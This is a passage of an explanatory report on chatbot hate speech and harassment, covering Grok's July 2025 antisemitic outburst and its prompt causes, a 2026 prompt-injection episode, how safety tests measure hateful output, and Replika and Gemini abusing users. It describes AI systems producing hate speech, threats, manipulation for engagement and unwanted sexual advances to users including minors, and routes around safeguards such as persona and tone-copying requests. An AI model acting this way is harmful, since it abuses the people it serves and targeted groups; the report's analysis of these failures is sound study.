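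xAI's engineers looked for the instructions at fault by running what they called ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see whether the problem disappears. They blamed three lines, which Willison (2025) reproduces. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people. Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and be engaging.

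These lines would produce a chatty answer in an ordinary thread, but in a thread full of jokes about Jews, the reply that best matches the tone is another such joke. The model can write one because it learned from many of them in pretraining. xAI concluded that the lines had made Grok reinforce hate speech already in a thread when it should have refused to respond.

The company insisted that the underlying language model had not changed and that no other Grok service was affected. Reports at the time are consistent with the second claim. In *No, Grok, No*, the AI blogger thezvi found no sign that the private version of Grok had behaved in the same way.

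Early press coverage focused on the 6 July prompt line about politically incorrect claims, which is not among the three lines xAI blamed. That line was probably not enough on its own to cause the hate speech. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* shows that the revised prompt again encouraged such claims, this time if they had empirical support. Yet when trolls called for the return of "MechaHitler", the relaunched bot dismissed it as a bug, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

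### The critics' objections

The historian Angus Johnston called the explanations from xAI and Musk "easily falsified". He wrote that Grok introduced the antisemitism in one of the most widely shared threads, where nobody had posted anything bigoted before it and several users objected without effect. *xAI and Grok apologize for 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports his objection, and Engadget also notes that some of the Nazi references came without prompting.

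Johnston's example is strong evidence against Musk's suggestion that users had simply manipulated a compliant bot. It is weaker evidence against xAI's longer account, because an instruction not to fear giving offence could produce a bigoted reply even in a thread with no hate speech. The hateful material could also have come from elsewhere on X, as CBS News noted that Grok seemed to be drawing information from far-right troll accounts. Still, xAI's statement focuses on hate speech that users had already posted, and at least one famous case doesn't fit that description.

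The code update of 7 July can't have caused anything Grok posted before it, and Daily Dot mentions strange posts going back to 5 July. thezvi describes an exchange, before the worst posts, in which Grok agreed that a particular group put subversive themes into Hollywood films, and it named Jewish executives. The user had asked a leading question but had not mentioned Jews.

Another possible cause is a larger change that xAI made to the prompt two days before the outburst. An observer quoted by thezvi noticed that this change removed warnings to be careful with X posts and search results. thezvi mainly suspects that xAI had fine-tuned the model towards Musk's politics, perhaps with emergent misalignment as a side effect. That is possible, but the evidence consists mostly of hints in Musk's posts, and the normal behaviour of the private version counts somewhat against it.

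Public evidence can settle some of this. Where a thread survives, anyone can read what came before Grok's reply, and the reply's date rules out any later changes as causes. Screenshots are weaker evidence because users can hide instructions in a message, as thezvi warns, and xAI deleted many of the originals. Grok's own explanations of its behaviour are almost no evidence, since a model doesn't reliably know how its developers configured it. To test the fine-tuning theory, outsiders would need the model's training records, the full context behind each reply and the results of xAI's ablations. Based on the public evidence, faulty instructions combined with hostile posts explain most of the outburst of 8 July, but not the milder antisemitism that preceded it.

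### How the two failures compare

| | Tay, March 2016 | Grok, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the hateful material | Users' messages, and perhaps the original training data | Pretraining data and posts on X |
| Point of failure | Copying on request, and possibly training on unfiltered conversations | Instructions to match the tone of a thread and not fear giving offence (xAI's account); perhaps earlier changes too |
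| Tests that could have caught it | An organised group of hostile testers, followed by neutral questions from new users | Running hostile and ordinary threads through the complete live system after every change |
| Time to shutdown | About 16 hours after launch | About 16 hours after the code update, and two days after the prompt change of 6 July |
| Remedy | Microsoft deleted posts and withdrew the bot | xAI deleted posts and the old instructions, rebuilt the system, retested it and added monitoring |

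### Why testing missed the problem

A test estimates how often a model fails in the situations that the testers try. The rate in public use depends on two things:

rate of hateful replies = sum over all kinds of context of (share of that kind × probability of a hateful reply in it)

Suppose a bot writes a hateful reply once in a million ordinary threads but once in a hundred hateful ones. A test with only ordinary threads will find a rate of one in a million. If 2% of real threads are hateful, the true rate is about one in 5,000 (0.02 × 0.01), 200 times higher than the test found. People looking for a scandal raise the share of hateful threads further, and they can try as often as they like.

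Microsoft had tested Tay on selected user groups, and the people who used it on Twitter were different, so the share of hostile messages changed. With Grok, the probability of a hateful reply to such messages changed as well. xAI says it tests the bot against simulated versions of X users, so hostile threads should not have been new to it. But test results from one set of instructions may not hold for another, even with the same model. xAI didn't explain in its apology how the update got past its usual tests. Afterwards it reran simulated versions of the threads that had gone wrong.

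Tests by *The New York Times*, summarised by The Decoder, showed how much a short instruction can change Grok's answers. After the prompt change of 6 July, the bot reversed its answer on political violence and associated the left with more incidents. By 11 July, updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, though it still leaned left on subjects such as abortion. The tests measured political slant, not hate speech, but they detected the effect of a changed instruction within days.

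Outside those 16 hours, Grok also matched the tone of threads. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, collected 182,707 public conversations involving Grok from March to early October 2025. Grok generally didn't give toxic replies to direct abuse, but users could get them by having it copy their tone or adopt a persona. The period includes July, so the faulty instructions may have caused some of these replies.

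xAI's remedy in May, publishing the system prompt, helped only partly. Journalists had noticed the new line about politically incorrect claims by 7 July, before the worst posts. But readers of a published prompt can't see any instructions that other code adds to it on the live system. On the evening of 8 July, xAI announced that it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which suggests that no effective filter had checked the bot's replies until then.

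The publicity then caused another problem. Days after the apology, xAI found that Grok 4, which had no surname, searched the web when asked for one and found the "MechaHitler" joke. The company changed the prompt again, as Willison reported on 15 July.

### Similar failures in 2026

In early March 2026, users on X began asking Grok for "vulgar" comments. Elliott's *Elon Musk's Grok blasted for 'sickening' racist rants in 'vulgar' X trend* reports that the replies included racist abuse about Islam and Hinduism. Other replies mocked football disasters and falsely blamed Liverpool supporters for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, in which 97 people died. Liverpool and Manchester United complained to X. When users objected to the Hillsborough post, Grok replied that football fans are not a protected group under British hate speech law. That may be right, but it doesn't justify the post to bereaved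 families, and the posts about religion were hate speech by any usual definition.

An X executive, Wifredo Fernández, told a committee of British MPs on 9 March that the company had acted on the posts and that its engineers were investigating (Carroll, 2026, *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough*). These users had openly asked for offensive text, and neither X nor the press reported a changed prompt. Grok seems simply to have failed to refuse, which is easier to test for than the failure of July 2025.

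The August 2026 incident was closer to the earlier one. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports that Grok posted a false criminal accusation against Musk and a call for his assassination. These posts were abuse of a named person, not hate speech. Grok blamed prompt injection, which means placing text where a model will read it and treat it as an instruction. Grok's own diagnosis deserves little weight, but the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), summarising an investigation by the magazine Futurism, reports that users had planted the claims in their own profiles. If so, strangers could still control what Grok posted by writing text for it to read, thirteen months after xAI rebuilt the system.

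## How is hateful output measured, and what do recent tests find?

Incidents like those involving Tay and Grok show what a chatbot can write, but not how often it happens. Developers and campaign groups run tests to find out, and their results can look contradictory. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that about 9 in every 100,000 of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies in ordinary use would break the company's rules on harassment. (A system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and safeguards.) OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published nine months earlier, reports that ChatGPT's default model failed 29% of the test conversations on threatening harassment. Around the same time, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested ChatGPT and gave it 57 out of 100, according to Jewish Insider's *ADL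 rates Anthropic's Claude best AI model at detecting antisemitism*. The models improved over those months, but most of the difference comes from what each test measures and which conversations it uses.

### Four questions that tests mix

A tester has at least four ways to bring up a hateful claim with a chatbot, such as the claim that members of one religion secretly control the banks.

| Question | What the user writes | What counts as failure | Test that comes closest |
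|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model write hate speech unprompted? | Why do banks collapse? | The reply blames the religion | RealToxicityPrompts |
| Does it write hate speech on request? | Write a speech blaming this religion for the crash | The model writes the speech | The repeated requests of Dutta and colleagues |
| Does it endorse a hateful claim? | Is it true that they control the banks? | The reply agrees, or finds some truth in it | The ADL's survey questions |
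| Does it challenge a hateful claim? | Summarise this pamphlet (which makes the claim) | The summary repeats the claim without comment | The ADL's document summaries |

The same model can do well on one question and badly on another. A chatbot that refuses to discuss religion will pass the first three questions and fail the fourth. One that plays villains convincingly may fail the second even if it never writes hateful content unasked. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026), which announced the results of its AI Index, reports that on average the models did best on survey questions and worst on document summaries. Some summaries gave arguments for a hateful theory without any counterarguments or any hint that it was harmful.

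Failing the fourth question is less serious than failing the others. A faithful summary of a hateful pamphlet doesn't attack anyone, so it isn't hate speech under the definition used here. However, a reader who takes the summary at face value may believe the pamphlet.

Some prejudice goes undetected by all four questions. Jeffay (2026), in *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds*, describes Israeli research in which popular chatbots tended to associate Jews with being privileged, dominant and hierarchical, and less with warmth and friendliness. A chatbot could have these associations and never write a sentence that anyone would report, but they might still influence which character it makes the greedy landlord in a story.

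### How a test is built

Testers choose their prompts in different ways. The ADL wrote prompts to imitate average users rather than people trying to make the chatbot misbehave. OpenAI takes difficult conversations from real use. Anthropic tests its models on clearly harmful requests in 16 policy areas and on harmless requests about the same subjects. The harmless requests are needed because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, that model refused none of the harmless requests when tested without a system prompt, and 0.34% of them on the company's website.

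Tests also differ in how many turns they grade. OpenAI's standard tests give the model a fixed conversation and grade only its final reply. In Anthropic's longer tests, the company's policy experts describe a user's character, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user, adapting to each reply. The tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout. Even a model with a 99% chance of giving an acceptable reply each time has only about an 82% chance (0.99^20) of getting through twenty replies without a failure. This calculation assumes the replies are independent, which is generous, since one bad reply can lead to others.

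The scoring rule decides what the final number means. OpenAI's main measure until recently was "not_unsafe":

not_unsafe = replies that do not break the company's policy / all graded replies

Under this rule, a flat refusal, a vague non-answer and an eloquent rebuttal of a racist claim all score the same. The ADL gives the rebuttal a higher score. Anthropic grades some borderline replies severely. If a model refuses a request about illegal drugs but then gives related practical detail, the reply may count as a failure even if it discourages drug use.

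Someone, or something, then has to apply the rule. The ADL used both human and AI judges, while OpenAI uses language models, which can grade far more text. Their mistakes matter most when violations are rare:

measured rate = true rate × share of violations caught + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

If 5 replies in 100,000 are hateful, and the judge catches 4 of them but also flags 5 harmless ones, the measured rate is 9 in 100,000. That is nearly twice the true rate, and more than half of the flagged replies are harmless. If the model fails a fifth of the time, as on some difficult tests, 5 false positives in 100,000 make no visible difference to the measured rate.

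### The laboratories' newest scores

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, matched or outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol in every safety category in tests with difficult prompts. In a separate test combining images with text, Astra's score for hate fell, but not by a statistically significant amount. Two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, did about as well as their predecessors. These results are for an earlier version than the one OpenAI now sells, which is covered in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November.

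Doing as well as GPT-5.6 Sol means getting close to full marks. The July card for GPT-5.6 gives these scores for hate and harassment together:

| Model | Score | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.808 | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.927 | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.943 | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.000 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.982 | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.000 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.000 | 0% |

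OpenAI's Production Benchmarks are sets of conversations that represent difficult cases from real use. The company built them around cases its existing models handled badly, because those models had come close to full marks on an older set of tests. It runs the benchmarks without the filters that protect the finished product, so the results reflect the model alone.

The improvement since GPT-5.1 looks real, because OpenAI ran all seven models on the same test. But the hate test, like the older set, can no longer separate the best models, and it may also be very small. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for the versions added to ChatGPT in August, reports scores of 0.982 for Sol and 0.965 for Luna. These scores match one and two failures in a set of 57 conversations (56/57 and 55/57). The number 57 is inferred from the decimals, and some older models' scores fit a slightly smaller set. If it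 is about right, Luna failed only one more conversation than Sol, and a perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that fails one such conversation in twenty would still pass all 57 about 5% of the time.

OpenAI merged its hate and harassment tests for the July card because they overlapped. As a result, an outsider can't tell whether the remaining failures are insults to a group or threats to a person.

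The October 2025 addendum still had separate categories. It compared the 15 August version of ChatGPT's default model with the 3 October update, which OpenAI released mainly to improve replies to people in distress.

| Category | August version | October version | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent hate | 0.800 | 0.853 | 27% |
| Threatening hate | 0.780 | 0.791 | 5% |
| Threatening harassment | 0.653 | 0.706 | 15% |

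After the update, the model still failed more than a quarter of the conversations about threatening harassment. It did much better, scoring 0.981, on prompts about abuse, disinformation and hate that included a known trick for getting around safeguards, even though that test sounds more severe. Perhaps developers find it easier to train a model against known tricks than against the messier conversations of real users.

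OpenAI advises against comparing scores from different cards because its policies, test conversations and graders change, so the October and July figures don't show that failures on hate fell from about 15% to 2%. The GPT-5.1 row in the July table is a better baseline for measuring progress.

Anthropic's main figure combines all 16 policy areas. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful requests, compared with 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. On Anthropic's website, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, Fable 5.1's rate was 99.53%. Failures were about eleven times as common without those instructions, which matters to businesses that build their own chatbots on the model. The overall rate is a poor guide to hate speech, because most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from requests about illegal substances, with smaller contributions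 from disordered eating and targeted violence.

In the long conversations on violent extremism, which are closer to the subject, Fable 5.1 did worse without a system prompt than its predecessor, Mythos 5. Anthropic's reviewers found it slightly more willing to speak as an extremist if the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. The effect of assigned characters that researchers measured in ChatGPT in 2023 evidently persists.

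### Why scores on hard cases are not rates in ordinary use

The Production Benchmarks test difficult conversations, so a 20% failure rate on them does not mean that one reply in five is hateful overall. The overall rate also depends on how common such conversations are, as with the hostile threads Grok encountered. If one conversation in a thousand is that difficult, and the model fails a fifth of these and none of the others, it fails 20 times in 100,000. Outsiders can't do this conversion for a real model because they don't know the share of difficult conversations.

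OpenAI's forecast avoids the problem by starting from ordinary conversations. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it worked like this:

1. OpenAI took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, using only text conversations and only those of users who let the company use their data to improve its models.
2. It removed the final reply from each conversation and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one.
3. An automated grader labelled the new replies that broke a policy.
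4. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.5 itself and compared the result with what GPT-5.5 had really written, to see how accurate the method was.

The forecast for harassment was 8.6 violations per 100,000 replies, or about one in 11,600. This rate did not differ significantly from GPT-5.5's. In the accuracy check, simulated and real rates typically differed by a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rarer violations. OpenAI also warns that its automated labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour, as in the example of the AI judge. The true rate could easily be half or twice the forecast, but it is very unlikely to be near 20%.

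At fifty million replies a day, this rate would still produce about 4,300 violations daily before any filtering. The forecast doesn't show how many users had asked for the abuse, so it can't separate the first two of the four questions either.

thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, welcomes the shift from difficult prompts to ordinary traffic. He doesn't much mind if determined users can get hateful statements out of a model, provided that such output is rare in practice. This is reasonable for a private chat in which the only reader is the person who asked. It works less well for a bot that posts in public, because hostile users can seek out the rare failures and show them to everyone, as they did with Grok. Nor does it help the target of someone who uses a chatbot to write threats. For those cases, the difficult prompts are the more relevant test.

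### The ADL's AI Index

The ADL published its first AI Index on 28 January 2026. ADL researchers held more than 25,000 chats with six models between August and October 2025, covering 37 sub-categories of anti-Jewish, anti-Zionist and extremist content. They used five formats: survey questions, open-ended prompts, multi-step conversations, document summaries and image interpretation. Claude scored highest with 80 out of 100, followed by ChatGPT (57), DeepSeek (50), Gemini (49), Llama (31) and Grok (21).

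The sample is large enough to make the overall ranking of the models fairly convincing, but it is small for more detailed comparisons. If the ADL spread its chats evenly, each model had about 113 per sub-category, or 23 for each format within a sub-category.

The ADL chose the most widely available models but identified them only by product name in its announcement, which is a weakness because products change. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model on 3 October, during the testing period, and the new version scored better on OpenAI's own hate tests. ChatGPT's score of 57 may therefore combine results from two models. Grok's score of 21 dates from the months after xAI had apologised for the outburst of July 2025 and rebuilt the system. All six companies have since released newer models or changed existing ones, and the ADL notes that the same tests might now give different results.

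#### What the scoring rewards

The index measures how well a model detects and counters hateful ideas, so it mostly concerns the third and fourth questions. Claude did well partly because it told users that the statements they had given it contained antisemitic conspiracy theories and historical errors. A model that only summarised the same statements accurately would lose points, so Grok's low score doesn't mean that four fifths of its replies were antisemitic.

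Some models produced hateful material themselves. When the testers asked for a video script, for example, some wrote lines for a presenter who claimed that Jewish control of central banks caused economic collapses. The ADL describes the prompts behind such output as relatively straightforward. Producing hateful material is a more serious failure than writing an uncritical summary, but a single score out of 100 combines the two.

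Whether a chatbot should always challenge a hateful text is debatable. A teenager who finds a pamphlet online and asks what it says would benefit from being told that its central claim is an old lie, but a historian who asks for summaries of forty such pamphlets does not need that explanation in every summary. OpenAI lists fewer "excessive or unnecessarily judgmental caveats" among the improvements in GPT-6 Astra, but such a change could lower a model's score on the ADL's index. A fairer test would vary the user's apparent purpose and score challenges only where a reader might plausibly be misled.

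#### The dispute over anti-Zionism

The ADL defines its anti-Zionist category as antisemitism that targets Zionists or Zionism. It has long argued that Zionism is the belief in the Jewish people's right to self-determination in their ancestral homeland, and that denying Jews a right that other peoples have is a form of discrimination. It also argues that "Zionist" often replaces "Jew" in old conspiracy theories. The International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's working definition of antisemitism, which many governments use, supports the first argument by including denial of the Jewish people's right to self-determination among its examples.

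Many scholars of antisemitism and the Middle East disagree. The Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism, which about 200 of them signed in 2021, holds that opposing Zionism as a form of nationalism is not in itself antisemitic. But it counts applying classic anti-Jewish stereotypes to Israel as antisemitic. The two sides therefore agree on much of what such a test might contain.

How much the dispute matters for the index depends on the prompts. The Jerusalem Post's *ADL* describes a later ADL study in which one prompt asked whether the United States was acting as a puppet for Zionists in attacking Iran. This is the old accusation of secret Jewish control with "Zionists" in place of "Jews", and a model should reject it. If a prompt instead asked whether Israelis and Palestinians should share a single state, and a balanced answer lost points, the score would measure agreement with the ADL's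 politics. The UN's working definition of hate speech excludes attacks on governments, so criticism of Israel's government would not qualify, but an attack on Jews that uses another word for them would.

The ADL was right to keep the anti-Jewish and anti-Zionist categories separate, since a reader who rejects the anti-Zionist one can still use the anti-Jewish results. The models generally did better on the anti-Jewish category. They may be more lenient towards anti-Zionist prejudice, or the anti-Zionist prompts may have included more questions on which reasonable people disagree. News coverage can blur the distinction. Jewish Insider wrote that the index had tested for bias against Jews and Israel, whereas the ADL's wording is bias against Jews and "Zionists/Zionism".

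### Which figures can be compared across companies?

Of these results, only the ADL's allow a direct comparison between companies, because it tested all six models during the same months. The comparison applies to antisemitism and extremism, as the ADL defines them, and to the model versions available in late 2025.

The companies' own figures can't be used to compare their models. GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.982 comes from difficult conversations about hate and harassment, while Fable 5.1's 94.67% comes from requests in 16 policy areas, most of them unrelated to hate. Each company also applies its own policy and grading rules. Anthropic warns against comparing even its own scores for long conversations across subjects, because it grades each subject differently.

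Comparisons within one company's table are more reliable than comparisons between companies. They can show whether a new model is worse than the previous one, which is the main thing a developer needs to know before release. To compare companies, an outside group would have to give every model the same prompts, record the exact versions, and test each one with and without the product's filters.

### Gaps in languages, groups and long conversations

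Most public results come from tests in English, and safeguards that work in English may fail in other languages. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, researchers for the later ADL study gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok eight prompts in English and Persian and collected 800 replies. All four did worse in Persian. When the researchers asked whether Iran spreads antisemitism, nearly every English reply said it does. The Persian replies were vaguer. One said only that many observers find the line between criticism of Israel and antisemitic stereotypes in Iran's official media "sometimes blurred".

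Another prompt used a Persian expression that turns the word for a Jew into an insult. The Persian replies treated the prompt as a political science question and rarely mentioned antisemitism. The Jerusalem Post reports that ChatGPT gave nearly 300 source links in its English replies and none in its Persian ones.

The difference between the languages was consistent, but the evidence is narrow. Eight hundred replies to eight questions, all asked in the middle of a war, show how the chatbots answer those questions but are a poor guide to their answers in Persian generally. Most of the reported failures were also evasions or half-agreement, not hate speech that originated with the chatbots. Anthropic tests its models in seven languages (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian), but its main table averages them, which could hide a weakness in one.

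Averages can hide differences between targeted groups in the same way. The ADL's index wasn't designed to measure how the six models treat Muslims, Roma or disabled people, and OpenAI publishes a single score for hate against all groups. The differences can be large. Dutta and colleagues found that PaLM 2 blocked far more requests about religious groups than about ethnic ones. If OpenAI's test has about 57 conversations, ten targeted groups would get fewer than six each on average, even if none of the conversations concerned harassment. That is too few to detect whether a model protects one group less well than another.

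Long conversations are the hardest to test. OpenAI now uses simulated users who respond to what the model writes, but it reports such tests only for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Its hate score still comes from fixed conversations. On the fixed set of prompts, the large gains in resistance to manipulation that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra come from questions about biology, violence and cybersecurity, so they may not extend to hate speech. Anthropic has more direct evidence of the difficulty, because its reviewers found that Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes agreed to something it had earlier refused. A test that grades one reply in a fixed conversation will miss the second failure unless the conversation stops at the moment the model gives in.

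## When do chatbots harass the people who use them?

Hate speech tests reveal little about chatbots that insult their own users or keep making sexual advances after a user says no. Most evidence on this kind of harm concerns AI companions, especially Replika and Character.AI. Conversations with them are private, so outsiders depend on what users choose to publish, testers who pose as users, and lawsuits.

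### Replika screenshots on Reddit

Users of Replika often post screenshots of their chats on r/replika, a large Reddit forum. Zhang and colleagues downloaded six years of these posts, up to March 2023. Software extracted the text and identified the speaker by each message's position on the screen. This produced 35,390 conversation excerpts, most of them only a few turns long, from 10,149 users.

Two researchers coded 2,000 excerpts by hand, and GPT-4o sorted the remaining 33,390. Each excerpt received at most one label, for its main harmful behaviour. GPT-4o agreed with the researchers on the hand-coded excerpts with a Cohen's kappa of 0.66 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect). That is acceptable, but low enough that the smaller counts are approximate.

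The study classed 10,314 excerpts, or 29%, as harmful.

| Category | Excerpts | Share of harmful excerpts | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 3,539 | 34.3% | Unwanted sexual advances, violent role play, encouragement of crime |
| Relational transgression | 2,676 | 25.9% | Disregard for the user's feelings, control, manipulation, "infidelity" |
| Misinformation | 1,931 | 18.7% | False claims about the world or about Replika itself |
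| Verbal abuse and hate | 972 | 9.4% | Insults and prejudiced remarks |
| Self-inflicted harm | 772 | 7.4% | Encouraging or making light of drug use or self-harm |
| Privacy violations | 424 | 4.1% | Suggestions that Replika is spying on someone |

The first category is broader than harassment as defined here and includes, for example, a chat in which Replika proposed robbing a bank for fun. The subcategories closest to harassment are sexual misconduct, with 1,678 excerpts, and verbal abuse, with 658. Together they make up about 23% of the harmful excerpts and 6.6% of all excerpts. These percentages are only a rough measure of harassment, because the sexual misconduct label also covers remarks that make light of unethical sexual practices, and some threats to the user are counted under physical aggression.

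Another 1,358 excerpts show disregard, which is close to what this report calls an insensitive reply. One user told Replika that their daughter had been bullied, and Replika replied that it was Monday and time to get back to work.

### Who started it?

Zhang and colleagues also assign Replika one of four roles, depending on who started the harmful behaviour and how directly Replika took part.

| | Replika takes part directly | Replika encourages or allows it |
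|---|---|---|
| Replika starts it | Perpetrator: it tells a user, "You're a failure" | Instigator: it brings up smoking drugs and calls it cool |
| The user starts it | Facilitator: it offers to help a user who wants to drink too much | Enabler: it agrees with a user who praises the Nazi leader Heinrich Himmler |

Harassment of the user mostly belongs in the top left cell. The study argues that the company's responsibility is most direct there, while its main fault in the bottom row is a lack of safeguards. The distinction is useful, but screenshots are a poor basis for applying it because a user can provoke Replika for ten minutes and then post only the insult. Some forum members gave the bot imaginary weapons to see what it would do.

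Role play makes the question even harder. In one excerpt, a user wrote that they had fallen to the ground, and Replika responded by describing shooting them in the head. The study treats Replika as the perpetrator. The user had started the scene but had not invited a killing, and their reply suggests real shock.

### Why the screenshots give no rate for all users

The figure of 29% describes posted screenshots. People post chats that are funny, touching or shocking, and few would bother with a dull one. The share of harmful excerpts among the posts is:

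share among posts = (r × h) / (r × h + (1 − r) × o)

Here r is the true share of exchanges that are harmful, and h and o are the chances that a user posts a harmful exchange and an ordinary one. If users are a hundred times as likely to post a harmful exchange as an ordinary one, a true rate of 0.4% would produce 29%. But if embarrassment keeps people from posting unwanted sexual messages, the forum could understate how common those are. Nobody outside the company can measure h or o.

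The people who post are also unusual, since Reddit's users tend to be young, male and comfortable with technology. The 10,149 users in the study are about one in a thousand of Replika's reported ten million. The study is good evidence of the kinds of abuse Replika produced, but it can't show how many users received them.

### Complaints of sexual harassment in app reviews

App reviews reach a different group of users. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, collected 154,315 English reviews of Replika from the American version of Google's app store, dated September 2017 to October 2023. They narrowed these down as follows:

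1. They removed 51,730 reviews that were very short or very long.
2. A program that detects sentiment kept the negative ones, which left 35,105.
3. GPT-3.5 picked out 1,040 that seemed to complain of sexual harassment by Replika.
4. Human readers rejected 240 of these as false positives, which left 800.

The human readers did not check every review that GPT-3.5 had passed over, so the true number of complaints may be higher. The 800 complaints make up about 0.5% of the reviews collected. Like the Reddit figure, this percentage does not measure the rate of harassment, since many users who dislike an app delete it without writing a review.

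Of the 800 reviews, 317 gave too little detail to classify. The most common specific complaint, made in 177 reviews, was that the sexual messages continued even after the user typed "no" or "stop" several times. Another 106 mentioned unwanted photos, which Replika either sent or asked for, and 79 said the advances began very early, sometimes within the first few messages.

In 85 reviews, users reported that Replika's safety tools had failed. Replika lets users vote down a reply and choose a relationship type, but reviewers wrote that neither had stopped the advances. One had chosen the "brother" setting to avoid flirting, and Replika flirted anyway. Some people who had paid for a romantic partner also complained, because they had agreed to romance but not to everything the bot then described.

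In 21 reviews, the writers said they were minors. One, who claimed to be in elementary school, wrote that Replika had flirted with them and called the two of them a couple. Another reported that sexual role play continued after they told the bot they were underage. Nobody could check these ages, but a chatbot should stop flirting or sexual role play when a user says they are a minor, whether or not it is true.

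Namvarpour and colleagues define AI-induced sexual harassment by the bot's behaviour and its effects, without requiring intent. They also compare it to an employer who makes a job conditional on putting up with advances. That comparison is weaker, because a user can delete an app far more easily than most people can leave a job. It fits better when someone has come to rely on the app for support, because leaving means losing that support. One reviewer had installed Replika to cope with anxiety and wrote that the experience was traumatic.

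### What caused the advances?

Neither study had access to Replika's training data or code. They can show what the bot did, but most of their explanations are inferences.

The evidence of harassment is strongest for paid intimacy features. In 93 reviews, users described flirtation or blurred sexual pictures followed by a subscription offer. Replika made one user such an offer at the seventh message, saying it "missed" them. Somebody designed the blurred picture and set its price, so this part of the behaviour was not an accident of word prediction.

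The timing of the complaints also fits this explanation. In September 2022 Replika's avatars began sending selfies, but at first only female avatars sent erotic ones. Male avatars began sending them in December, when complaints of sexual harassment peaked at 2.97% of that month's reviews. (The paper prints December 2023, but its data end before then.) Early in 2023, after hostile press coverage and after Italy banned it from using Italians' personal data, the company restricted erotic role play, and complaints fell sharply. Zhang and colleagues report that the company restored the feature for selected users a month later.

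Complaints rose and fell with the features, but this doesn't prove that the features caused all of the change. Press coverage may have prompted people to write reviews, and some users had complained since the launch in 2017. It is only an inference that commercial motives explain advances that were not followed by a sales offer.

Training on romantic role play is a plausible cause of harassment, but nobody has demonstrated it. Replika's chief executive wrote that by August 2021 the app used its own version of GPT-2, fine-tuned on user feedback. If people who enjoyed romance rated romantic replies highly, fine-tuning would have made such replies more likely for everybody, including those who wanted a friend. Some users suspected something similar and blamed "toxic users" for the bot's behaviour, but Zhang and colleagues could not confirm it. Comparing versions trained with and without the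 romantic feedback would test this explanation.

Language models imitate earlier turns, as Grok's replies to hostile threads suggest, and this could explain how a violent scene gets worse. It is a weaker explanation for advances in a bot's first few messages, when there is little to imitate. But after a user refuses, the context contains the bot's earlier advances as well as the refusal, and the model may continue the pattern of advances. Neither study tested this.

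It is harder to establish that Replika's training rewarded engagement. When a user asked whether to leave work early, Replika said yes, because the user wanted to spend more time with it. Such replies would help a company that profits from long conversations. But a model could also have learned to be clingy from romantic fiction, and neither study shows that the company trained Replika to prolong its chats.

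Weak memory may explain some cases. One reviewer told Replika that they had a boyfriend and wanted only friendship, but it made sexual remarks on the second day, when the first conversation was probably no longer in its context. Forgetting cannot explain why a bot continues in the next message after a user says "stop", because that word is still in its context. The reviews show that Replika ignored refusals, but the role of memory is inferred.

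### Gemini's message to a student

In November 2024, Google's Gemini called a graduate student in Michigan a burden on society and asked him to die. The conversation had involved no romance, role play or apparent provocation. He was using Gemini for coursework on the problems of older people, and it had given many ordinary answers before it responded this way to a true-or-false question about children who live with their grandparents.

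Google told CBS News that language models sometimes give nonsensical responses, that this one broke its policies, and that it had taken action to prevent similar ones. It did not explain in the statement why the failure happened. "Nonsensical" is an odd description of the message, which made no sense as an answer to the question but was fluent and addressed its reader directly.

The student published the conversation on Google's website through Gemini's own sharing feature. This and Google's statement make a forged screenshot very unlikely. In the transcript, the student doesn't insult Gemini or ask for abuse. The shared page leaves out the system prompt, the probabilities the model calculated, and anything else in the context that wasn't shared, so it can't fully rule out a provocation that readers can't see.

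Some of the earlier questions were about the abuse of elderly people, and one guess is that this made cruel language slightly more likely than in a chat about algebra. The reply could also have been one of the rare vile ones that any very large service produces. Google could tell these explanations apart by running the same context through the same version of the model many thousands of times and counting the abusive answers.

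### Character.AI and minors

Character.AI lets users write a character and publish it for others to talk to. The company's model generates the character's messages, so a sexual message may result partly from another user's description of the character and partly from the company's training and filters.

Whether a child wants a chatbot's messages should not decide whether they count as harassment. A character presented as an adult should not court a thirteen-year-old, even if the child plays along.

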